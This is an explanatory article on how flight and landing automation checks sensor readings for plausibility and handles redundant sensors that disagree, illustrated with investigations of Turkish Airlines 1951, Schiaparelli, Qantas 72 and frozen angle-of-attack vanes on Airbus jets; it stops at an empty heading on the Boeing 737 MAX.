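# How automation should check its sensors, notice when its design assumptions fail, and report what is abnormal

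## What is a sanity check, and why is automation now asked to make it?

A sanity check, or plausibility check, tests whether a reading could be true, given physics, other readings and recent history. Airline cockpits have long relied on people to make these checks. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA by the avionics maker Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, describes how two pilots normally share the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments and displays, talks to air traffic control and assists. They can swap roles, so each must be competent at both. Both pilots compare the altimeter, airspeed indicator and compass with what they see through the window and feel in their bodies. When something does not fit, one can keep flying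 while the other works out why.

Autopilots and flight management computers already do much of the flying, but each does a well-defined job, mostly within one subsystem, and the pilots integrate the results. Manufacturers now propose flying large airliners with one pilot at the controls for part of the journey. The automation would then have to do some of the checking that the second pilot does now.

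### The basic terms

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a fault, which is the cause of a problem, from an error, which is an incorrect value inside the system, and a failure, which is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. For example, ice in an airspeed probe is a sensor fault, the resulting false speed in the flight computer is an error, and it is a failure if the autopilot pitches the aircraft up in response. A sanity check has to catch the wrong value before anything acts on it, so that the error does not lead to a failure.

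Many sensor units send a validity flag with each reading, marking it usable or not. The flag covers only the faults that the unit's self-test can find. Designers therefore add redundant sensors that measure the same quantity, so that a comparison can expose one that disagrees. They also add monitors, which are components that check other components during operation and raise an alert or trigger a response. A monitor can be much simpler than the component it checks. In an example from Alves and colleagues, software that decides when to retract the landing gear may need complex logic, while a monitor might check only that the wheels are up whenever the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or faster than 250 knots, except in emergencies. Monitors can also raise an alert when nothing is wrong, called a false alarm, or fail to raise one when there is a fault, called a missed detection.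 Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, counts false alarms as a danger as well as a nuisance.

A design assumption is a condition that the designers took to be true and that the system's safety depends on. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. For a car, it might be divided motorways in dry weather. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a design assumption fails during a journey, the safety case no longer covers what the system is doing, even if every part of the system is working correctly.

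### One altitude reading, three explanations

Suppose an aircraft leaves 12,000 feet and descends at 1,500 feet per minute. After two minutes it should be at 9,000 feet, but the altimeter reads 11,000.

The sensor may be wrong. A barometric altimeter measures air pressure through the static port, a small opening in the aircraft's skin. If ice seals the port forty seconds into the descent, the reading sticks at 11,000 feet while the aircraft continues down through 9,000. The validity flag may well stay good, because the electronics are measuring the trapped air correctly. The automation should stop using the reading, switch to another source such as satellite altitude, and tell the pilot. If it steepened the descent to correct the apparent 2,000-foot error, it would fly a working aircraft towards the ground.

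The reading may instead be true and the situation abnormal. Perhaps the engines never came back to idle, and the aircraft has been losing only 500 feet per minute. Discarding the reading would then be a mistake, because it is the best evidence of the problem. The automation should keep using the altimeter, correct the flight path, look for the cause and report it.

The reading may also be true and the aircraft fine, while the machine's model of what is normal is wrong. For example, a controller may have stopped the descent at 11,000 feet because of traffic below, and the pilot levelled off by hand, but nobody updated the plan from which the machine calculated the expected altitude of 9,000 feet. The expectation needs replacing, and the sensor and flight path should be left alone. Descending to 9,000 feet would take the aircraft towards the traffic.

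A mistaken plan is fairly easy to correct, but a mistaken design assumption is harder. For example, the designers might have calculated descent rates for a range of weights that the aircraft now exceeds. A new clearance does not fix that, and every other check that relies on the same calculation becomes doubtful too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unforeseen interactions among components that all work as specified. Their examples of such failures, or of component faults that escalated into them, include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

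The 11,000 reading fits all three explanations, so the automation needs other data to choose between them. A satellite altitude near 9,000 feet points to the altimeter, thrust above idle points to the engines, and a record of the controller's instruction points to the plan. The vertical speed indicator is less helpful. Alves and colleagues list its agreement with the altimeter as a normal check during descent, but the two instruments commonly draw on the same static pressure. The indicator would show zero with a sealed port and also after a deliberate level-off, so it would agree with the altimeter in both cases.

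### Why handing over to the pilot no longer suffices

Conventional automation mostly avoids having to choose among these explanations. When it detects a situation beyond its certified capability, such as too many faulty or inconsistent sensor readings, it disconnects and the pilots take over. Alves and colleagues point out that this design assumes it is safe to disconnect the automation and return control to a human, and that the standard hazard analyses mostly do not examine this assumption. Rushby writes that such automation "dumps a difficult situation in the pilot's lap, without warning", whereas human pilots hand over in a structured way, with the words "your airplane" and "my airplane".

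The assumption was already under strain on Flight 447, which had a full crew. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes used to measure airspeed. At high cruising altitude the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is small, and Alves and colleagues write that there is no safe way to fly without airspeed data. The recommended procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant. One person still has to do that while another looks for the cause, and a lone pilot may already be fighting a cockpit fire. A NASA workshop report on the assurance of autonomous systems also lists how to reason about the moment of hand-over as an open question.

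The most detailed recent evidence on smaller crews comes from Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025). Their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, examined a proposal under which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps, in stretches of about 120 to 150 minutes. In their scenario of a deviation from the target airspeed, the pilot has to respond at once, may face several confusing indications from one underlying failure, and has nobody to cross-check the diagnosis. The sleeping colleague cannot help quickly. Earlier literature puts sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, at up to 35 minutes. The project's own simulator sessions found no such effect on crew performance after an interrupted rest, though crews did report difficulty working as a team again. For a loss of airspeed, even a delay far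 shorter than 35 minutes would be too long.

In another of the project's simulator experiments, a pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. That is a single incident, but almost all the participants raised concerns about the missing cross-check. Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet identified a technical or procedural replacement for it. Manufacturers had not given them details of all their planned systems, so the conclusion covers only what outsiders could assess in 2025 and does not prove that a replacement is impossible.

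Regulators have become cautious about single-pilot operations. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wants advanced flight-deck technology developed and evaluated first, with a "smart cockpit" as the longer-term aim. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot replace a pilot without reducing safety. Pilots' jobs are at stake, but IFALPA's reading of the present evidence matches EASA's.

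The argument has also reached small jets in the United States. In September, Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the Federal Aviation Administration had withdrawn an authorisation to fly certain Cessna Citations with one pilot. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the former rules. The second reason concerns how people used the authorisation more than the equipment. By late October, the agency was considering restoring single-pilot operations through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

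### What a machine co-pilot would have to monitor

The 2018 study for NASA started from the same reduced crew and worked out what the machine would have to do. It concerns "increasingly autonomous" systems, which Rushby, one of its contributors, defines as systems that use machine learning and advanced AI for flight assistance short of full autonomy. The team took an experienced corporate-jet pilot through cruise, approach and an emergency landing, and recorded what triggers each task, what information it needs and what it produces. In one scenario, an aircraft is at 35,000 feet between Seattle and Phoenix with a clogged tube in the system that supplies airspeed and altitude. The study lists two actions for this event: the pilots monitor the instruments and discover the fault, then they perform the checklist. The checklist is already on paper, but it is harder to specify how a pilot discovers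 the fault.

Alves and colleagues wrote sample requirements in a restricted form of English in which "while" introduces a state, "when" a normal trigger and "if" an abnormal one. Their example for instrument monitoring is low flight over a crowded area. While the machine is acting as the pilot monitoring, and when the altimeter shows 1,000 feet or less above the tallest obstacle within 2,000 feet horizontally, it must register that the aircraft is below its minimum safe altitude and alert the crew. This requirement assumes the altimeter is correct. An altimeter stuck at 11,000 feet would never trigger the alert, so a requirement like this one needs a second that tests the reading itself.

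System monitoring combines several indications into a judgement about the state of the aircraft. For example, an approach counts as stable when the aircraft is in its landing configuration, its airspeed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, though the published rule leaves further conditions unspecified. Diagnosis also uses cues that no cockpit display shows. In a propeller aircraft, a pilot recognises carburettor ice from falling engine speed, noise and vibration. A drop in fuel flow, odd readings for fan speed and exhaust gas, and a loud noise from the engine compartment can together reveal serious engine damage early.

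To monitor its environment, the machine needs cameras, radar and software that interprets their data. The worked example is the weather minimum for flying by sight in Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around many busy American airports: 3 statute miles of visibility, with the aircraft at least 500 feet below any cloud, 1,000 feet above it or 2,000 feet from it horizontally. If a flight under visual rules meets worse conditions, the machine must request clearance to continue on instruments, or turn away if the aircraft lacks the equipment. These minima work much like the boundary of an operational design domain, and the machine can respect them only if it can measure visibility and its distance from cloud.

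Alves and colleagues write that instrument monitoring is a challenge because nobody has systematically documented the rules and relationships between instruments that pilots "know". For example, a steady fall in airspeed can mean ice on the wings, but how large a fall requires action depends on the type and size of the aircraft. A pilot with long experience of that type is likely to recognise the problem sooner than a novice. Engineers can write such knowledge as explicit rules or train a learning system on pilots' behaviour, but Alves and colleagues expect both to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances. Software could also work out its actions from a model of a complete flight, but this depends on the model being right.

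Unlike the person it would replace, a machine can read sensor data directly rather than through a display, and it can keep comparing instruments without tiring. Alves and colleagues think that such a system could have analysed trends after the pitot tubes froze and switched quickly to more reliable data, though this is a judgement, not a test result. They also see a drawback in direct access, because the machine may receive different data from what the pilot sees on the display. The two may then reach conflicting conclusions about the aircraft without either being able to identify the cause.

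To take over the checking that a second pilot does, automation needs four capabilities. It must check its readings and notice when a design assumption no longer holds. It must also make a call-out, a message that tells the responsible human that something is abnormal, in time for that person to act. The NASA study treats making call-outs as part of crew teamwork. Until the human responds, the automation must keep the aircraft safe, if necessary through a fallback, the simpler or safer behaviour that a system adopts when its normal function can no longer be trusted.

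## How can a machine tell that a single reading is implausible?

The simplest sanity checks, six of which are common, need only one signal and its recent history. They take little computing and can run before any other part of the system uses the reading.

| Test | Rejects a reading when | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | the quantity could never take that value | broken wires, short circuits, gross scaling errors | any false value inside the limits |
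| Rate of change | it differs from the last one by more than the vehicle could have moved | sudden jumps, single corrupted readings | slow drift, stuck sensors |
| Frozen value | it repeats for longer than the true quantity could stay still | stuck sensors | a stuck sensor whose electronics still add some flicker |
| Noise | recent readings scatter much more or much less than usual | loose connectors, interference, some blockages | a constant offset, smooth drift |
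| Age | its time stamp or message counter is too old | lost connections, a computer that keeps resending the last value | fresh readings that are false |
| Validity flag | the sensor unit itself reports a fault | whatever the unit's self-test covers | a false value from electronics that work |

The altimeter that sticks at 11,000 feet when ice seals its static port passes the range check, because aircraft do fly at that height, and the rate check, because a stuck reading does not jump. It also keeps sending fresh messages marked valid. The remaining checks, for frozen values and noise, can catch the fault because the last digits of a healthy altimeter's reading flicker as the aircraft moves and the air pressure fluctuates. But even these checks can fail if the unit rounds its output to, say, the nearest 20 feet, because a constant reading is then normal in level flight.

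Designers set the limits from what the vehicle can do, plus an allowance for noise. Suppose an aircraft never descends faster than 6,000 feet per minute, or 100 feet per second. At ten readings a second, its altitude should fall by no more than 10 feet between readings. If the noise on each reading has a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 5 feet, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 7 feet, which is 5 × √2. Allowing three standard deviations adds 21 feet, so the check rejects changes of more than 31 feet. A drift of one foot per second stays far below that limit but makes the altimeter 3,600 feet wrong after an hour. To catch the drift, the system needs another sensor or a prediction from a model.

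The rate check also needs a rule for what happens after a jump. If it compares each reading with the one before, it rejects the jump itself but accepts every later reading at the false value, because the readings have stopped changing. If it compares each reading with the last good one, the allowance has to grow by 100 feet every second, since the aircraft keeps moving, and a false value 2,000 feet away becomes acceptable after 20 seconds. Locking the sensor out for the rest of the flight avoids both problems, but it means the aircraft can lose the use of a good sensor because of a momentary glitch.

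### How often a check rejects good readings

Suppose a sensor produces ten readings a second, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise that is independent from one reading to the next. A check that rejects any reading more than three standard deviations from the expected value will reject 0.27% of good readings. At 36,000 readings an hour, that is about 97 good readings rejected every hour, or one every 37 seconds on average, which is too often to alert a pilot each time.

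A common remedy is a persistence requirement, which means the system acts only after several rejections in a row. The probability of three in a row is 0.0027 × 0.0027 × 0.0027, or about 2 in 100 million. At 36,000 readings an hour, that is about 0.0007 false alarms an hour, or one in roughly 1,400 hours. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would still have three or four false alarms a day from this one sensor.

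This improvement delays detection by at least 0.2 seconds, the time between the first and third readings, and it misses faults that affect only one or two readings. The delay is longer for small faults. If a fault shifts every reading by three standard deviations, about half of them cross the limit. A check on single readings then takes two readings on average to detect the fault, or 0.2 seconds, while the three-in-a-row check takes 14, or 1.4 seconds. For a shift of two standard deviations, the averages are 0.6 seconds and about 30 seconds. The designer could instead keep the single-reading check and widen its limit to about 5.6 standard deviations, which gives the same false alarm rate. The wider limit catches large, brief faults at once but is much worse at catching small ones.

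All these figures depend on the noise being independent, and often it is not. A gust or a vibration can push many successive readings in the same direction. Smoothing has a similar effect. If a sensor reports the average of its last ten measurements, each output shares nine of them with the previous output. One large error then makes the next reading likely to be wrong too, so multiplying the three probabilities no longer gives the right answer.

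Suppose that after one good reading crosses the limit, the next has a 50% chance of crossing it too. The check still rejects 97 good readings an hour, but they now come in runs of two on average, so there are about 49 runs an hour. A quarter of the runs reach three readings, so the persistence requirement lets through about 12 false alarms an hour, some 17,000 times as many as the calculation for independent noise predicted. Engineers can avoid this mistake by counting false alarms in recorded operating data. They can also space the three readings far enough apart for the noise to change between them, but if the noise takes two seconds to change, the check needs at least four seconds to confirm a fault.

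### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol, killing nine of the 135 people on board. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the accident began with a false reading of −8 feet from the left radio altimeter. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing how long a radio signal takes to reach the ground and return.

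The 737 has two of these altimeters, and each attaches a label to every height it sends. "Normal" marks the height as usable, "fail warn" marks a fault, and "non computed data" means the returning signal is too weak to use, as happens on every flight once the aircraft climbs above the instrument's range. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left sent "fail warn", but the left altimeter sent −8 feet with the label "normal".

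The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which cuts thrust to idle just before the wheels touch the runway. It enters this mode only when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to one. The false height met the first condition, and the crew's settings met the others as the aircraft began its descent from 2,000 feet. According to Boeing's account in FlightGlobal, thrust went to idle and stayed there for about 1 minute 40 seconds. Meanwhile the autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway, and the speed fell.

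The displays showed the word "RETARD", but Dekker (2023) points out in a human factors report on the accident that no autothrottle indication in the cockpit was unique to the flare mode. The crew did not notice the falling speed until the stall warning went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, and the autothrottle pulled them back. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft had already stalled. The Dutch Safety Board also faulted the crew's monitoring and their decision to continue an approach that was not yet stable, so the altimeter was only one of several causes.

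A range check with the right limits would have caught the −8-foot reading. On the ground, valid readings run from −2 to −6 feet, and the Board states that −8 cannot occur in reality. But −8 was within the instrument's design range, and the displays accept anything from −20 to 2,500 feet. A lower limit of −6 feet would have rejected it, though by a margin of only two feet. The flight recorder shows that the altimeter briefly gave −6 and −7 before one of the −8 readings, and the −6 would have passed. A check on the rate of change is a useful second test. The errors began soon after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through about 400 feet, and a fall from there to −8 feet within a second would mean a descent of more than 24,000 feet per minute.

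The altimeter had already read −8 about nine minutes before the thrust reduction, when the aircraft was above 8,000 feet and a false landing gear warning sounded. A check could also have required the implausible reading to persist for several seconds and still acted long before the approach.

The aircraft could also already respond to a failed reading, so designers would have had to add only the check itself. If a check had changed the label to "fail warn", the autothrottle would have switched to the right-hand altimeter, which was working, and the captain's display would have shown a red "RA".

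The validity flag failed because the self-test did not cover this fault. The left altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the accident. Its manufacturer suggested that the signal might have gone from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground, so that the electronics timed a real signal over the wrong path. The investigators could not confirm a single cause. Boeing estimated that in 2008 its 737s of this generation had 456 incidents in which a radio altimeter gave a false height with no warning on the display, and 2,075 in which a warning appeared or the altimeter did not work at all. By that estimate, nearly one failure in five went unflagged. Even a correct flag helps only if the receiving system acts on it. In tests after the accident, another supplier's autothrottle for the 737 used heights labelled "non computed data" to enter the flare mode, contrary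 to its design.

Boeing's safety board had already reviewed the problem in 2004, after two approaches on which the autothrottle entered flare mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet following readings of −7 and −8. It concluded that pilots had enough warnings to step in and that the problem did not affect safety. A review of a similar incident in 2005 reached the same conclusion, but recommended changing the altimeter's software filter to make false signals less likely. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed with the 2004 conclusion and recommended that Boeing make the radio altimeter more reliable. It also recommended that the American and European regulators have the autothrottle's response to false heights evaluated and improved, and that Boeing and both regulators assess an audible low-speed warning. The recommendations do not prescribe a particular plausibility check.

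### The Schiaparelli Mars lander

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. It carried one inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, and a radar that measures distance to the ground. The computer worked out which way the lander was pointing by adding up the measured rotation over time. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres and 1,730 kilometres per hour. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the inquiry report, describes what followed.

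As the parachute inflated, the lander swung at about 2.5 cycles per second, and its rotation rate briefly exceeded the maximum the unit could measure. The unit correctly raised a flag to show that it had reached this limit, a condition called saturation. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. *Bad IMU Data Doomed ESA's Schiaparelli Lander* quotes ESA's statement that the output was saturated for about one second. By the end, the computer's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

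The project team had expected the flag to stay up for only 15 milliseconds. If the error grew evenly to 165 degrees in a second, 15 milliseconds would have added about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded in that case. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the unit was delivered.

The radar later gave correct distances. The software converted each distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine is negative for angles between 90 and 180 degrees. With a distance of 4 kilometres and an angle of 165 degrees, for example, the formula gives an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

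The software compared the radar with the inertial unit, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. Its designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from the radar. Because the lander could not land without the radar, the software used the radar data anyway, without checking the calculated orientation. Three seconds later it released the parachute, because the calculated altitude was below the limit for doing so. It fired the landing engines for only three seconds, because the lander's calculated energy, which depended partly on altitude, was already below the threshold for switching them off. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

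A check on the sign of the altitude would have caught the error, with at least eight seconds to do so before the parachute came off. The same rule would not work on a 737, whose radio altimeter correctly reads below zero on the ground. Tolker-Nielsen recommends the sign check and several others. The software should check the orientation, reject a change in altitude from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second, and reject a vertical acceleration greater than gravity during the final descent. It should also compare altitude and acceleration with the timeline engineers calculated before the flight.

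A frozen-value check on the rotation rate could have caught the fault much earlier. At 2.5 swings per second, the lander reverses direction every 0.2 seconds, so a rotation rate that stays at its maximum for a full second cannot be real. If the software had stopped using the rate after 0.2 seconds, the error would have been about 33 degrees by the same rough arithmetic. The calculated altitude would have been about 16% too low, but still positive.

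The next step was harder than on the 737 because Schiaparelli had no second inertial unit to switch to. Rejecting the negative altitude would have left the computer with no altitude at all, and the sign alone did not show whether the radar or the orientation was at fault. The inquiry believed a soft landing might still have been possible with the equipment on board. The computer could have used the radar to work out how far the lander was tilted from the vertical and then recalculated the altitude, but the software had no back-up mode for this. Tolker-Nielsen therefore recommends designing such modes together with the sanity checks, and suggests that later landers could ignore the inertial unit while the parachute opens.

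## Which sensor should it believe when its sensors disagree?

Schiaparelli had no second inertial unit to compare with its first, and the autothrottle of the 737 that crashed at Amsterdam never compared the aircraft's two radio altimeters. How much a comparison can reveal depends on the number of sensors.

A computer with only one sensor has nothing to compare the reading with. With two sensors, it can detect a fault when the two disagree, but the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. With three, if one reading is bad, the other two still agree and the computer can follow the majority.

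In the talk *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lala (2019), a designer of fault-tolerant flight computers, distinguishes fail-safe systems, which can disengage and stop safely after one fault, from fail-operational systems, which keep all their safety-critical functions running. Two sensors are enough for a fail-safe system, provided it can do without the reading. Flight controls that cannot do without the reading need at least three. Lala places cars between the two, because a car only has to keep working in a reduced form for the short time it takes to reach a safe place.

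The accidents in this section all involve angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls above a critical angle, losing much of its lift. Small vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure angle of attack by turning to line up with the airflow.

Suppose three vanes read 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees. The mean is 18.3 degrees, which is far from all three readings and could suggest a stall. The median, or middle value, is 2.3. If the bad vane read 90 degrees instead, the mean would rise to 31.5 but the median would still be 2.3. When only one of three readings is wrong, the median always lies within the range of the two good ones. If the bad reading is above or below both good readings, the median is the good reading closer to it. If the bad reading is between them, it becomes the median, but its error is too small to matter.

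The median masks a faulty sensor but still includes its reading. If the first vane stays at 50.6 and a second one later sticks at 48, the median becomes 48. The computer therefore also has to reject a sensor that stays far from the other two, which leaves only two to compare.

Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so designers must choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement and how long it must last. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* quotes the French accident investigators on the limits used in the 737-800, an older model than the 737 MAX. The "AOA DISAGREE" alert appears when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for at least 10 seconds. For airspeed, the limits are 5 knots and 5 seconds. The delay makes false alarms rarer, as it does for a single sensor. However, because of the 10-degree threshold, a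 vane could be 9 degrees wrong for a whole flight without triggering the alert.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down twice in less than three minutes. The first time, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, the cause was a rare sensor fault combined with a flaw in how the flight computers handled it.

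The aircraft had three units that supplied air and motion data, each connected to its own vane. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes. The unit was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. It still marked its air data as valid, because its self-test did not cover this kind of fault. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout.

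A plain median would have ignored the spikes, but Airbus had a reason not to use one here. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, and a vote then rejects the correct one on the left. In December 1991, the computers on a test flight of the closely related A340 did reject vane 1 when it was right and the other two were temporarily wrong. Airbus redesigned the calculation. The final version averaged vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and used the median of all three only as a check. It worked as follows:

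1. The computers read all three vanes 25 times a second. If the readings agreed, they used the average of vanes 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.
2. If vane 1 or vane 2 was too far from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any vane stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were over, they took one fresh average of vanes 1 and 2, without limiting the change and without checking it against the median.

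Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time for which the aircraft could rely on a remembered value while manoeuvring. The computers therefore had to accept a new value before they could start another hold. A single short spike would be over by then. On flight 72, however, a second spike was in progress when the hold ended. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation, with these approximate values:

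| Time since first spike began | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | false spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| up to 1.2 seconds | normal, then a second spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the average of the two |
| 1.6 seconds | normal | normal | falling gradually from 26° |
| 3 seconds | normal | normal | low enough for the nose-down command to end |

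At 26 degrees, the aircraft would have been close to or beyond a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. They moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees. Stall protection contributed 4 degrees, and a separate correction for flight at high speed contributed 6. The limit on the rate of change, which normally softens false jumps, then prolonged this one by slowing the return to the true angle. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds. During that time, the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect.

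In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. It concluded that false angle-of-attack data could cause one only if two units were wrong at once, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus knew that single spikes occurred, but had never seen a unit produce many on one flight. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking the possible inputs in each mode of the calculation, especially at the transitions between modes. They would have been looking for a very rare problem, since this was the only accident of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s.

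The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) describes Airbus's new software, which still averages vanes 1 and 2 but no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It adds consistency checks on the three vanes, and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack values oscillate. Qantas's A330s all had an interim version by November 2009. Until then, crews relied on a new procedure for switching off the faulty unit. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit within 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a pitch-down.

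### When one unit sends different values to different computers

The spikes on flight 72 also made healthy flight computers appear faulty. Each of the A330's three primary computers has two channels, one that issues commands and one that repeats the calculation as a check. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, which normally makes the check more robust. But because the spikes came and went, the two channels calculated different elevator positions.

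Computer 1 registered a fault and gave up control of the elevators. Computer 3 took over as master but dropped out about a second later because its channels disagreed too. Computer 2 then took charge and commanded the second pitch-down because it used the same flawed calculation. By the end, the aircraft had lost its automatic trim and some of its protections, although its flight computers had all worked as designed.

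A fault is Byzantine if one unit sends different information to different receivers. The name comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A weak signal can cause a Byzantine fault because a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1 may register as 0 in one computer and 1 in another.

A vote among sensors does not fully solve this problem, because the computers may receive different readings from the same sensor. Suppose two good sensors read 2.1 and 2.9, and a faulty third sends 1 to computer A and 50 to computer B. The median is 2.1 in A and 2.9 in B. Both values are reasonable, but if the aircraft must act when the value exceeds 2.5, B will act and A will not.

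The computers can avoid this if they exchange their sensor readings before they vote. Two computers, A and B, are not enough, because if the sensor sends 2 to A and 50 to B, and B then reports the 50 to A, A cannot determine whether the sensor is faulty or B corrupted the message.

With a third computer, C, each computer has its own report of what the sensor sent and one from each of the other two. If the sensor is faulty, all three computers hold the same three reports and calculate the same median. If the sensor is healthy and C is faulty, A and B each have two correct reports out of three, so their medians are correct.

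Tolerating one Byzantine fault therefore takes four participants (here, one sensor and three computers) and two rounds of messages. Each reading requires nine messages instead of three, because each computer must also send a report to the other two. In general, tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants and f + 1 rounds, so tolerating two requires seven participants and three rounds. Digital signatures reduce the number of participants needed, because the other computers can detect any change to a signed message, but the system must then create and check a signature for every message. With or without signatures, the exchange ensures that the healthy computers vote on the same numbers, but those numbers can still be wrong.

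### Two frozen vanes near Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after flight 72, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was carrying out a check flight. The Flight Safety Foundation, in an account based on the French investigation, traces the accident partly to a wash three days earlier, when workers rinsed off dust with high-pressure water, probably without properly masking the vanes. Water entered at least two of the three sensors, froze soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and fixed vanes 1 and 2 at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees.

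Those angles were normal for cruise, so at first there was no disagreement to detect. Later, at about 4,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to test its protection against stalling. The true angle of attack rose, but two of the three readings did not change. The median could not exceed 4.2 degrees, however high the third reading went. If vane 3 had read 15 degrees, for example, a vote would have classed it as faulty.

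The captain pulled the sidestick all the way back, expecting the protection to activate, but it never did, and at 99 knots a stall warning sounded. The recording ended 62 seconds later. The crew's actions also contributed. The manual required at least 10,000 feet for this test, and during the attempted recovery the captain did not correct the trim, which had moved fully nose-up.

The stall warning came from vane 3, the only one still reading correctly. It could sound because it did not depend on the majority. According to the ATSB, the redesigned A330 no longer gives stall warnings based on a unit once the computers have rejected that unit because of its angle-of-attack data. This rule would have spared the crew of flight 72 many false warnings. But if two vanes froze as they did near Perpignan, and the computers rejected the third, the same rule could suppress the only correct warning.

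In November 2014, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa A321 over northern Spain. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, vanes 1 and 2 froze during the climb and read 4.5 degrees. The flight computer disregarded vane 3, which was working correctly. The protection activates at an angle that depends on speed, and at Mach 0.675 that angle was only 4.2 degrees. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose, although the aircraft was not near a stall.

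The aircraft lost 4,000 feet, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that the pilots had to hold the sidestick about two-thirds of the way back to fly level. Maintenance staff on the ground first suggested switching off unit 3, which was connected to the working vane, but this had no effect. They then looked at the readings and concluded that vanes 1 and 2 had probably frozen. The nose-down command ended when the crew switched off unit 2.

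Checking each vane before the vote might have exposed the false majority near Perpignan. Vanes 1 and 2 did not move while the aircraft slowed from 167 to 99 knots, which is the kind of fault a frozen-value test is designed to detect. Removing both vanes would have left the computers with only one reading, too few for a vote, but they could still have warned the crew that the protection was unavailable before the captain relied on it.

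### The Boeing 737 MAX

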